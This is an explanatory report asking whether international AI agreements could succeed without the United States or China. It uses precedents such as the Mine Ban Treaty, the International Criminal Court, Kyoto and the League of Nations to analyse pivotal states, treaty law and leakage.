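# International AI agreements without the United States or China, and what past treaties without great powers can teach

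## The question and the five precedents

An international regime is the set of rules, institutions and practices by which states govern a matter together, and most regimes rest on a treaty. Several well-known regimes have operated without one or more of the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines and do not belong to the International Criminal Court, but both regimes still operate. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations, and historians often count its absence among the reasons the League failed.

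The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. A few firms in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and either government, or both, might refuse to join an international agreement about them. An AI treaty might still work without them, as a landmine treaty can without the United States, Russia and China, but their absence could matter more. A landmine treaty obliges each member to give up its own mines, whereas much of what an AI treaty might restrict happens inside the United States and China.

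Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* describes a series of major treaties that other states concluded without the support of the United States, China, India or Russia, and often against their sustained opposition. Such treaties are hard to explain under prominent theories of international relations, in which powerful states make and enforce the rules. Bower argues that a treaty creates social expectations that put pressure on both members and non-parties (states that have not ratified the treaty or have left it). Bower's test case is the landmine ban, but one favourable case cannot settle whether the argument extends to AI.

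### The five cases

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the production, use, storage and transfer of mines that their victims set off. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's membership page, *Universalization*, lists 162 members, with China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the non-members. People usually cite the treaty as one that survived, but five European members have recently left. They gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

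The Rome Statute, a treaty, established the International Criminal Court in 2002 to try individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts cannot or will not. The United States, Russia and China are not parties. The court is also usually considered a survivor, but its position is less secure than it was. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reports that the court has 125 members, that five countries announced their departure within a year, and that the United States is campaigning for more to leave.

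Two of the cases concern climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, Canada later withdrew, and most accounts treat it as a failure. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country set its own target. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but nearly every other state stayed, so Paris is usually counted among the agreements that survived.

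The League of Nations is the standard example of a regime severely weakened by a great power's absence. It was founded in 1920 to keep the peace by settling disputes and imposing sanctions on aggressors. President Woodrow Wilson had championed it, but the US Senate refused its consent and the United States never joined. Japan, Germany and Italy left during the 1930s.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

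*Article 36*, an explanatory page on the UN Watercourses Convention, likens a treaty to a contract, which can be in force only for those who agreed to it. Agreement usually takes two steps, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs treaties between states, sets the rules for both. A government first signs. In most cases signing does not bind it to the treaty's terms, but it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States, for example, signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 and wrote to the United Nations in May 2002 that it would not become a party.

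The second step is ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to the treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty will require. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which the treaty establishing the League failed to win. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

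A treaty binds the states that ratified it only once it enters into force, which happens when the conditions in its text are met. Article 126 of the Rome Statute, in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required sixty ratifications and then a wait of at least sixty days. States that join later also wait at least sixty days. *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, in the Dutch government's treaty register Verdragenbank, lists Armenia as signing in October 1999, ratifying on 14 November 2023 and becoming a party on 1 February 2024. It lists Algeria as signing in December 2000, with no ratification.

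If a treaty does not set a condition for entering into force, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first, which gives each of them a veto. Drafters commonly require a fixed number of ratifications instead. Some also require ratification by a certain category of states, which can restore a state's veto if the requirement cannot be met without that state. Drafters of an AI agreement who expect a great power to stay out need to get this clause right before any other.

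Leaving a treaty also follows a procedure, in which a member gives written notice and then waits. The wait for the Mine Ban Treaty is six months. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) dates the notices of Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia to 27 June 2025, so the treaty stopped binding them that December. A member that is at war when the six months run out has to stay until the war ends. The wait for the Rome Statute is a year. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a departing state still owes its unpaid contributions and must cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member. The Vienna Convention allows a government to revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. Hungary announced its exit from the International Criminal Court in 2025, but after an election its parliament voted to stay.

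A member generally has no right to leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Even then, the member must give twelve months' notice.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps the training of AI systems. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a system at the cap and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and members would want to be free of the cap before the outsider could overtake them. Four months would fall at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, most of which require longer notice. However, so short a period makes each member's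 promise worth less to the others, who would have only those four months to react to a departure.

### What a non-party owes, and how a treaty reaches a firm

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligation for a non-party unless that state accepts the obligation in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because a non-party is presumed to assent to a right that the members intend to give it. The members of an AI agreement could therefore offer a non-party access to their safety research without waiting for its signature, but they could not oblige it to report anything in return.

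Custom is the main exception. When states generally follow a rule and regard it as law, it can bind a non-party even if it first appeared in a treaty. This normally takes years of wide practice, and a state that objects from the start is usually not bound. Subject to their other treaties, members also remain free to criticise a non-party, withhold things from it and apply their own laws on their own territory.

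Treaties bind governments, which then have to pass the duties on to companies. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states, and a firm cannot ratify one. In the text of the Mine Ban Treaty published by UNMAS, the United Nations' mine action service, each member undertakes to destroy the stockpiled mines that it owns or that are under its "jurisdiction or control". To reach private persons and manufacturers, Canada passed its *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997), which received assent a few days before the treaty opened for signature. A government that has ratified a treaty cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to carry it out, but a government has no treaty duty to pass a law like Canada's until it ratifies.

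How far a treaty's rules reach companies can vary even among its members. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has written a treaty on AI. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*, each party may apply the treaty's provisions directly to private companies or take alternative measures of its own. The United States and its non-European allies had pressed for the second option.

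A treaty reaches an AI developer only through a government with authority over the developer or part of its business. A member country can regulate what an American company sells to customers in that country, but it cannot order the company to stop training a system in Texas.

### What an AI agreement might be for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out research tasks without being built for any one of them. Training and running these systems takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that they are developed only in the United States and China. The cost keeps others out. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States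 and China* projects that five American companies will make over $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. This report uses "middle powers" to mean states with advanced economies or large markets that do not build frontier AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Canada and most members of the European Union, though scholars disagree on how to define the term.

States could want several different things from an agreement on such systems. The least demanding is to share information, such as accident reports, safety test results and warnings about misuse. This may not need a treaty. Governments have so far preferred declarations, which states often choose because they create no binding duties. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two of them, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China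 supported, and a statement from a Paris summit in February 2025, which China endorsed and the United States refused.

A second purpose is to set standards, such as a common method for testing whether a system can help someone build a weapon, so that countries can interpret each other's results. A third is to govern domestic use, with each member regulating how its own public bodies and companies apply AI, whoever built the system. The Council of Europe's treaty is largely of this kind.

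The most demanding purpose is to limit AI development itself. Finke's model agreement caps the compute that anyone may use to train one system, and assumes that China and all NATO members have signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI that far exceeds human abilities, has the United States and China lead the coalition and make up the first executive council. In a proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong, middle powers would instead form the coalition first and use trade restrictions, among other means, to press the superpowers to join.

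The draft treaty on superintelligence calls American and Chinese participation key to "any AI agreement". That is plausible for a limit on development, but much less obvious for rules on how a Spanish hospital uses a diagnostic system, which Spain can write and enforce whatever Washington does. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) makes a similar distinction: policy made where developers build AI has outsized influence worldwide, but the countries that only use AI have a large part in deciding how it affects people's lives. Those countries may also have some influence over the developers. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could attach conditions to market access. Whether a state is pivotal, meaning that a regime cannot reach its stated goal without it, therefore depends on the goal.

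### Survival and effect

The usual verdicts on the five cases combine two outcomes that can occur separately. One is survival, which means that a regime's treaty stays in force and its institutions keep working. Survival is not hard legally, since under the Vienna Convention a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The Rome Statute required sixty ratifications, but it would remain in force with forty members.

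A regime has an effect if the problem it addresses is smaller than it would have been without the regime. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Some governments ratify a ban on something they had already given up, so their perfect compliance is little evidence that the treaty had an effect. If Bower is right about social pressure, a treaty may also change the conduct of states that never joined, so a count of members could understate its effect.

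The end of a regime does not always mean failure. Finke distinguishes agreements that end because they have achieved their purpose from those that a member leaves before then. A ceiling on AI training, for example, would have succeeded if it lapsed once researchers had learned to safely build the systems it prohibited.

Suppose that a hundred states, without the United States or China, ratify a ceiling on training compute, set up a budget and an annual conference, and all comply. If none of them was ever going to train a system above the ceiling, the agreement has directly restrained nobody, and it can have an effect only through whatever pressure its members can put on the two countries outside. An institution can also survive in law after it has failed, as the League of Nations did until April 1946, more than six years after the outbreak of the war it had been founded to prevent.

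## What makes an absent state pivotal

The absence of one state can defeat a treaty's purpose, while the absence of many others may matter little. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) call a state critical if the goal of a norm, a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, is compromised without it. Which states are critical depends on the issue. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the landmine ban because it had nothing to give up. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 may have helped persuade other governments to join later that year.

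A government can also be critical to a treaty because others respect it. South Africa's support for the landmine ban under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, especially in Africa. But this kind of influence affects which states join, and a state with few mines can have a lot of it.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms spread in stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments, often over decades. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow much faster, partly to look legitimate and fit in with their peers. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this tipping point rarely comes before a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Support for the landmine ban reached 60 states, again about a third,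 in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

The one-third figure describes past cases but doesn't explain them. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and say that scholars have no theory of why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They suggest that entry into force may be a useful sign that a norm has reached critical mass, but a treaty's drafters choose how many ratifications it needs and could choose a lower number.

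A norm can spread without the support of every critical state. The United States at first supported a landmine ban and then refused to join the treaty, but the norm spread anyway. The United States had mines, so by Finnemore and Sikkink's criterion it was critical to eliminating them, and its refusal held back that goal. A limit on frontier AI could likewise spread as a norm while a critical state's refusal holds back its goal.

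### Law, conduct and enforcement

A state is "pivotal" only if the goal cannot be reached without it, whatever the other states do, which makes the term stricter than "critical". One treaty may depend on different states for different things.

A state is legally pivotal if a treaty cannot enter into force until that state ratifies, and functionally pivotal if its conduct decides whether the regime meets its goal. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia was legally pivotal and the United States was functionally pivotal. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Global Public Goods Cross Cutting Issues*, explains that once the United States had declined to ratify, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified, but Barrett expected the treaty to make no material difference to atmospheric greenhouse gases without the United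 States.

A state is pivotal for enforcement if sanctions or arrests fail without its help, even if it breaks no rule itself. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, class stopping the smuggling of endangered species or ozone-damaging chemicals as a case in which the smallest effort matters most, because smugglers look for the laxest port and strict customs officers elsewhere do little to stop them. They list treaty verification, by contrast, among the cases in which the largest effort matters most, since one government with good satellites can inform all the others. A regime might thus manage without a great power's customs service but be badly weakened without its intelligence agencies.

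A pivotal state need not be large or a hegemon (a state strong enough to make rules for others and enforce them). The Task Force's introduction suggests that the eradication of smallpox may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, which would make Sudan pivotal to that effort.

"Veto player" is a closer match, but it refers to an actor that must consent before a decision can be made. A legally pivotal state has such a veto only until the treaty enters into force. A functionally pivotal state can defeat the treaty's goal without a veto, by carrying on as before.

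### A test

The test for a functionally pivotal state compares what is possible with it and without it. Let N be the group of all states, T the goal, and G(N) the best result that all of them can achieve together. Let G(N − i) be the best result that the others can achieve while state i goes its own way. State i is pivotal for T if

G(N) ≥ T and G(N − i) < T.

The first half of the test excludes goals that are out of reach even when every state cooperates, since no single state's absence causes the failure. Whether a state is pivotal also depends on the level of T, so a state can be pivotal for halving pollution but not for cutting it by a tenth. The "best result" includes anything members can achieve by pressuring the outsider. If members need a state's compliance but can secure it by refusing to trade with that state, its absence from the treaty is not pivotal.

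Calculating G requires knowing how the efforts of separate states combine, which economists call the aggregation rule or aggregator technology. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler 2021), a survey of research on goods whose benefits cross borders, lists this rule among four properties that affect the prospects of supplying such a good. The others are whether one country's use leaves less for the rest, whether anyone can be excluded, and how far the benefits spread. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of the n states.

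| Rule | Result G | Example | State i is pivotal for T if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | the others' efforts cannot add up to T |
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ | Reducing acid rain, where upwind countries count for more | the others' weighted efforts cannot add up to T |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease | it will not make an effort of T by itself |
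| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Inventing a vaccine | no other state can reach T |
| Threshold | 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | Assembling a peacekeeping force big enough for its task | the others' efforts cannot add up to T |

The same states are pivotal whether the benefit grows with the sum of contributions or appears only once that sum reaches a threshold. If one of those states stays out, the others still get some benefit under a sum, but under a threshold they may achieve nothing, as when a peacekeeping force is too small to separate two armies.

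Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) set out two alternatives, in which the supply depends on the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is, so any one islander can limit everyone's protection. The shortfall in voluntary effort tends to be milder under this rule than under a sum, because an islander who skimps cannot rely on the neighbours to make up the difference. The shortfall is worse under best shot, where everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else.

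Many real problems fall between these rules. In a later paper, Hirshleifer ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. If every weight is one, the result is the ordinary sum, and if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest-link rule. Arce and Sandler call the cases in between "weaker-link". In one of their numerical examples, two units of effort are worth 4 to each country if each contributes one, but only 3 if one country contributes both. In such cases, the other countries can partly make up for an absent state by contributing more.

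### Five invented states

Suppose five states, A to E, carry out some dangerous activity. Their capabilities are 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, totalling 100, and the target of a treaty is to remove 70. Without A, the other four can remove only 50, so A is pivotal. Without B, the others can remove exactly 70, so neither B nor any of the three smaller states is pivotal. If the target rises to 75, B becomes pivotal too. If it falls to 45, no single state is pivotal, but A and B are pivotal as a pair, because C, D and E can remove only 20.

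Now suppose that the harm depends on the most capable unrestrained state, and that a disaster becomes possible once that state is above a danger line. If the line is at 40, only A is pivotal. If it is at 25, both A and B are. The pivotal states are exactly those above the line. The harm follows the best-shot rule because one state is enough to cause it, so restraint is a weakest-link problem for the states above the line.

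The same treaty can succeed or fail depending on which rule is used to judge it. If A, C, D and E join and B refuses, the treaty covers 70 per cent of all capability. It meets a summed target of 70 but fails completely against a danger line of 25, because B alone is above that line. Anyone who judges a treaty by the share of the activity its members control is assuming that the total harm is the sum of each state's contribution.

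Governments may not know where a danger line lies. If it could be anywhere between 25 and 40, nobody can say whether B is pivotal. Experiments in which groups must contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe suggest that such uncertainty is itself damaging. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* combines its own results with earlier ones and concludes that uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value before groups act collectively. Even in one version with a warning that gave a narrow range for the threshold, the groups did not contribute the total of $132 that would have averted the catastrophe for certain. Governments have more at stake than the players in an experiment and more time to bargain, but they would face the same temptation to assume that the line is high and the absent state harmless.

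### Leakage

The example so far assumes that B does not respond when the others hold back, but an outsider often does. Leakage is the share of members' restraint that is undone because the restricted activity grows or moves outside the regime. The term comes mostly from climate policy. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines it as a ratio:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ reduction in emissions inside.

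The IPCC describes two ways that restricting emissions in member countries can raise emissions elsewhere. Restrictions raise the cost of fuel at home, so production may move to countries with laxer rules. Members also buy less fuel, which lowers its world price and encourages outsiders to burn more. A rule against relocation would not prevent this second effect.

If members cut R and the leakage rate is l, the net reduction is only (1 − l) × R. Suppose that B stays out of the treaty, the others give up all 70 of their units, and leakage is 20 per cent. B then gains 14 units, so the net reduction is 56. Leakage has made B pivotal for the target of 70, which the others could otherwise have met without it. It has also raised B's own capability from 30 to 44, above a danger line of 40. The members could avoid that second problem with a narrower treaty that only cut A from 50 to 40. At the same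 leakage rate, B would gain just 2 units and reach 32, well below the line.

Estimates of leakage vary widely. The IPCC reports that Paltsev's model of the Kyoto Protocol gave a rate of 10.5 per cent, with a range of 5 to 15. Babiker's model, which assumed that large plants have a cost advantage and that buyers do not care where a product comes from, gave rates from 25 to 130 per cent. A rate above 100 per cent means that members' cuts raise total world emissions. The IPCC thought such high rates unlikely in practice, because they apply when most of the emission cuts come from industries that can easily move abroad, and governments had tended to exempt or protect those industries.

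*Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) found that theoretical models disagree about the size of carbon leakage and even about whether it is positive. The paper used changes in energy prices across 38 countries to estimate leakage, and concluded that it varies with a country's size and openness to trade and could be larger than earlier estimates suggest. An estimate from one country or industry is thus a poor guide to another.

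Leakage can exceed 100 per cent in computing too. Bitcoin miners earn new units of the currency by running specialised computers, which they can move abroad. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases in which a ban would raise global emissions, because each tonne saved at home would lead to more than a tonne elsewhere. This can happen even if the amount of computing stays the same, because miners may move to places with dirtier electricity. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that people use "leakage" for production or investment that moves abroad as well as for emissions, and that each kind calls for a different remedy. For example, a government could lose a whole industry to a country with cleaner power and still reduce world emissions.

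A treaty's design affects how much of the activity it restricts moves to non-parties. Pirlot's *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* compares four hypothetical climate regimes and argues that a regime's legal rules help determine whether such leakage is a threat at all. A factory's emissions remain capped if it moves to another country with a binding cap, but not if it moves to a non-party. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals and in products that use them. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, this prevented industries from moving to non-parties while still selling to members.

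The trade restrictions also made it more expensive to stay out as more countries joined. In *Book Review*, on Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) reports Barrett's view that these restrictions largely explain why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, since manufacturers had fairly cheap substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals but nothing comparable for fossil fuels. Similar restrictions may therefore fail when what countries must give up is expensive to replace.

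### Kinds of absence

Knowing that a state has not ratified a treaty tells us little about what it is doing. Some outsiders follow the rules without accepting them. In the test, their efforts count as much as a member's, except that they can stop at any time without giving notice. Other outsiders neither conform nor ignore the rules. In the 1990s, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that it recognised the emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. That is reasonable evidence that the norm existed, but the United States was still refusing to comply.

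An indifferent outsider follows its own plans without trying to help or harm the regime. The test assumes this case. The main danger is leakage, because the outsider can undo the members' work just by responding to prices.

An obstructing outsider tries to reduce what the members can do, for example by penalising them or urging them to leave, as the United States is doing with the International Criminal Court. Such a state can do more damage than its own capability suggests. If A refused to join the invented treaty and also persuaded C to leave, the remaining members could remove 40 units instead of 50.

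An outsider can also build a rival regime, whose effect again depends on the aggregation rule. If efforts add up, a rival club that cuts pollution in its own way contributes to the same total. Common standards, however, are valuable because everyone uses the same one. Barrett's example is the side of the road people drive on. No treaty has to enforce the choice, and Gibraltar switched sides in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic to and from Spain. A large outsider with its own standard may similarly draw members away without threatening anyone.

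The last kind of absentee is a member that leaves. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites work by Hovi and colleagues, who argue that a climate treaty needs to give countries separate incentives to ratify with deep commitments, to stay in, and to comply. A treaty may therefore attract members but fail to keep them. A departure can do more harm than a refusal to join, because other members may already have closed factories or destroyed weapons in reliance on the departing state's promise.

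Members might try to prevent this by threatening to abandon their own obligations if anyone leaves. Barrett explains why the threat works better in small groups. The punishment must be severe enough to deter a country from leaving, and it must be credible, meaning that the other members are better off carrying it out than not. Two countries that share a lake can credibly threaten to resume polluting it, because each finds it worthwhile to clean up only if the other does. In a large group, members who stop supplying a public good to punish one country may harm themselves more than they gain. Barrett's example is Kyoto, which other countries went ahead with after the United States refused to take part. Their decision preserved the treaty, but it also meant that the United States lost little by staying out.

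### Four questions for each precedent

The first question is whether the treaty entered into force and lasted. Official records usually show this, although a regime that keeps its treaty but loses its members or budget has lasted only in a limited sense.

A treaty's members may do only what they would have done anyway. The Helsinki Protocol required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels. Arce and Sandler report that when governments adopted it in July 1985, most signatories had already met the target or were well on the way. On average, countries had made two-thirds of the required cut before the treaty was drafted. The countries that find a treaty easy to meet are the most likely to sign it, and Arce and Sandler say that recent environmental treaties have tended to follow this pattern.

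Changes in what non-parties say are easier to find than changes in what they do. Finnemore and Sikkink advise keeping the two apart, so that researchers do not use the same behaviour to show both that a norm exists and that it had an effect. The timing of a change and the reasons officials gave for it can help show whether the treaty caused it. If a non-party stopped buying a weapon years before the treaty, or because it had found a better one, the treaty regime explains little of the change.

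The final question is whether the regime met its goal. This must be the goal the regime set itself, at a stated level, because a state can be pivotal at one level and not at another. Barrett would add that meeting the goal must leave the world better off, since some goals cost more than they are worth. A treaty to reduce an industry's pollution can also meet its target because the industry went bankrupt, rather than because of the treaty.

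## Benefits that members produce for themselves: the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997, entered into force in March 1999 and is still in force, without the United States, Russia or China as members. Its supporters made this possible by moving the negotiations out of a forum where any of the three could have blocked them.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Until 1996, governments negotiated about landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its meetings decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In May 1996, governments agreed on a revised protocol on mines. The Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Landmine Policy Complies with International Law* explains that the protocol regulates the weapons without prohibiting them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery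 must be able to destroy and deactivate themselves, and deminers must be able to detect any anti-personnel mine. The protocol has 106 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Governments that wanted a ban then began separate talks. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the conference by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. They negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

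In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines from being removed, a nine-year delay before the main prohibitions applied to it, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and the treaty they adopted allows no reservations (conditions that a state attaches to its own membership). Any forty ratifications were enough to bring the treaty into force, so no particular state's ratification was legally necessary.

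The Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* objects that the Ottawa process was meant to weaken democratic states in favour of unaccountable campaign groups, and that it mistook moral fervour for verifiable commitments. The point about verification has some force, because the treaty has no standing inspectorate and relies on members' own annual reports. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which lobbied for the treaty, does much of the checking through its yearly report, Landmine Monitor. But supporters had little prospect of a stricter treaty with the United States in it, since the consensus forum had just agreed on a protocol without a ban.

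Great-power opposition may have helped the landmine treaty gain members. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) studied this treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. Petrova argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, when campaigners and a few leading states push for it. Scholars usually say that norms emerge thanks to great powers or in spite of them. In Petrova's account, governments joined well before the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, because they wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it. This could explain how a treaty gains members quickly without the great powers, but not why it would work without them.

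### What each member does at home

A mine injures people near where it was laid, often years after the fighting ends. A country that clears its own land therefore protects its own farmers and children, whatever the United States or China does. The treaty's main duties follow this pattern. Each member must stop using mines, destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its territory within ten, with extensions available for clearance.

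There is also little leakage. If Mozambique clears a minefield, that gives no other country a reason to lay one. A mine factory could move to a non-party, but the treaty bars members from buying its mines.

The treaty's results appear mostly in its member states. According to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), published by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group, deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. Members accounted for 95 per cent of the cleared land, and three of them, Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, for 81 per cent. Croatia is now officially free of known mines. Between 1999 and late 2025, 31 members finished clearing their land, according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

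Landmine Monitor listed at least 57 contaminated states and other areas that year, of which 32 were members with clearance deadlines and 22 were non-parties. Members made up a little over half of the contaminated places and did nearly all of the clearing. This does not prove that the treaty caused the clearing, since countries that already intended to remove their mines are the most likely to join.

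Destroyed stockpiles are better evidence that members gave something up. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to earlier editions of Landmine Monitor. Some of these were old and due for disposal, but Finland, which joined in 2012 and had long planned to use mines against an invasion, destroyed about a million. Members may keep a few mines to train deminers, but Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000 in 2025.

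The weak point in this arrangement is money. Many contaminated countries are poor, and the United States, though outside the treaty, was the largest donor to mine clearance. The Nation Thailand's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reports that the United States supplied about a third of international funding, and that programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe closed after it cut its funding in 2025. Clearance fell that year. The United States was not pivotal by the test in the previous section, because other rich countries could have paid for those programmes, but they did not replace the lost funding.

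Rules on how members use AI at home, such as a ban on unreliable face recognition by their own police, would also let members produce the benefits for themselves, but a limit on training frontier AI would not.

### Whether the outsiders adapted

The treaty's defenders also claim that it changed the conduct of countries that never joined. Bower found widespread changes among members and non-members, including the United States.

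Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* describes how this pressure might work. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians drew American officials into a long debate about the harm that mines do to civilians. To reduce the criticism, officials gradually accepted the humanitarian terms of the debate while still rejecting the treaty. Once they accepted that mines were a problem, they had to look for alternatives and change doctrine, tactics and purchasing, and each step narrowed the next administration's choices. Bower argues that by 2014 the United States had in effect abandoned the weapon.

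American policy has gone back and forth since then. The table lists the main changes since 2004. "Non-persistent" mines are designed to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

| Year | President | Where US forces may use anti-personnel mines | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush | No general geographic limit | Phases out persistent mines |
| 2014 | Obama | Korean Peninsula only | No new mines that violate the treaty; destroys stocks not needed for Korea |
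| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if non-persistent | Regional commanders can authorise use |
| 2022 | Biden | Korean Peninsula only | No production, and no transfers except for demining or destruction |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, if non-persistent | Regional commanders can authorise use; no destruction of working stocks |

US conduct changed much less than US policy. Just Security's *Undermining Norms*, which Bower co-wrote in 2021, reports that US forces had not used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one minor exception in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States had exported none since 1992 and, according to CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), had made none since 1997. The 2020 policy allowed the Pentagon to use mines almost anywhere, but the relevant budget for the following year contained no money for new ones. The existing mines' batteries cannot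 be replaced, so the stockpile was slowly expiring.

The first clear break came in November 2024, when the Biden administration approved the transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, followed by a second batch twelve days later. Biden had promised to restrict the weapon, and the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that the transfers violated his administration's own 2022 policy.

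The second Trump administration went further in a memorandum of 2 December 2025. In it, the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered a new landmine policy within 90 days and issued interim rules that apply until the secretary signs it. The interim rules allow the department to develop and produce non-persistent mines, which could end a production pause that had lasted since 1997. They still forbid the use of persistent mines, and commanders may authorise non-persistent ones only in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. These limits are stricter in some respects than the 1996 protocol but fall well short of the treaty's ban.

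Russia never adapted in this way. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), Landmine Monitor's researchers described extensive Russian use of mines in Ukraine. Since late 2023, they had found pictures posted by Russian forces of at least four types of anti-personnel mine delivered by drone. China has also kept its mines, but it has sent observers to the treaty's meetings, and Landmine Monitor has not recently reported new use there. However, China has not fought a major war for decades, so it has given up little by not using mines.

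### Other reasons for American restraint

American forces last used mines in large numbers six years before the treaty existed, and exports stopped five years before it, which weakens the case that the treaty restrained the United States. Campaigners were already at work by 1992, so their pressure may explain the end of exports, but the treaty cannot. The treaty could still explain why the restraint lasted through two decades of war in Afghanistan and Iraq.

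The military value of mines is disputed. Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines* cites a 1996 Red Cross study that found no conflict in which mines had played a major role in the outcome. It adds that American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use them for fear of killing their own troops. Yet the Pentagon has fought for thirty years to keep them. The main reason, CNA explains, is that the Pentagon considers mines necessary to defend South Korea. According to the 2025 memorandum, they slow an enemy down and let a smaller force hold its ground. Armies sometimes defend weapons of little value, but five European governments have also recently judged mines worth having, despite some diplomatic damage.

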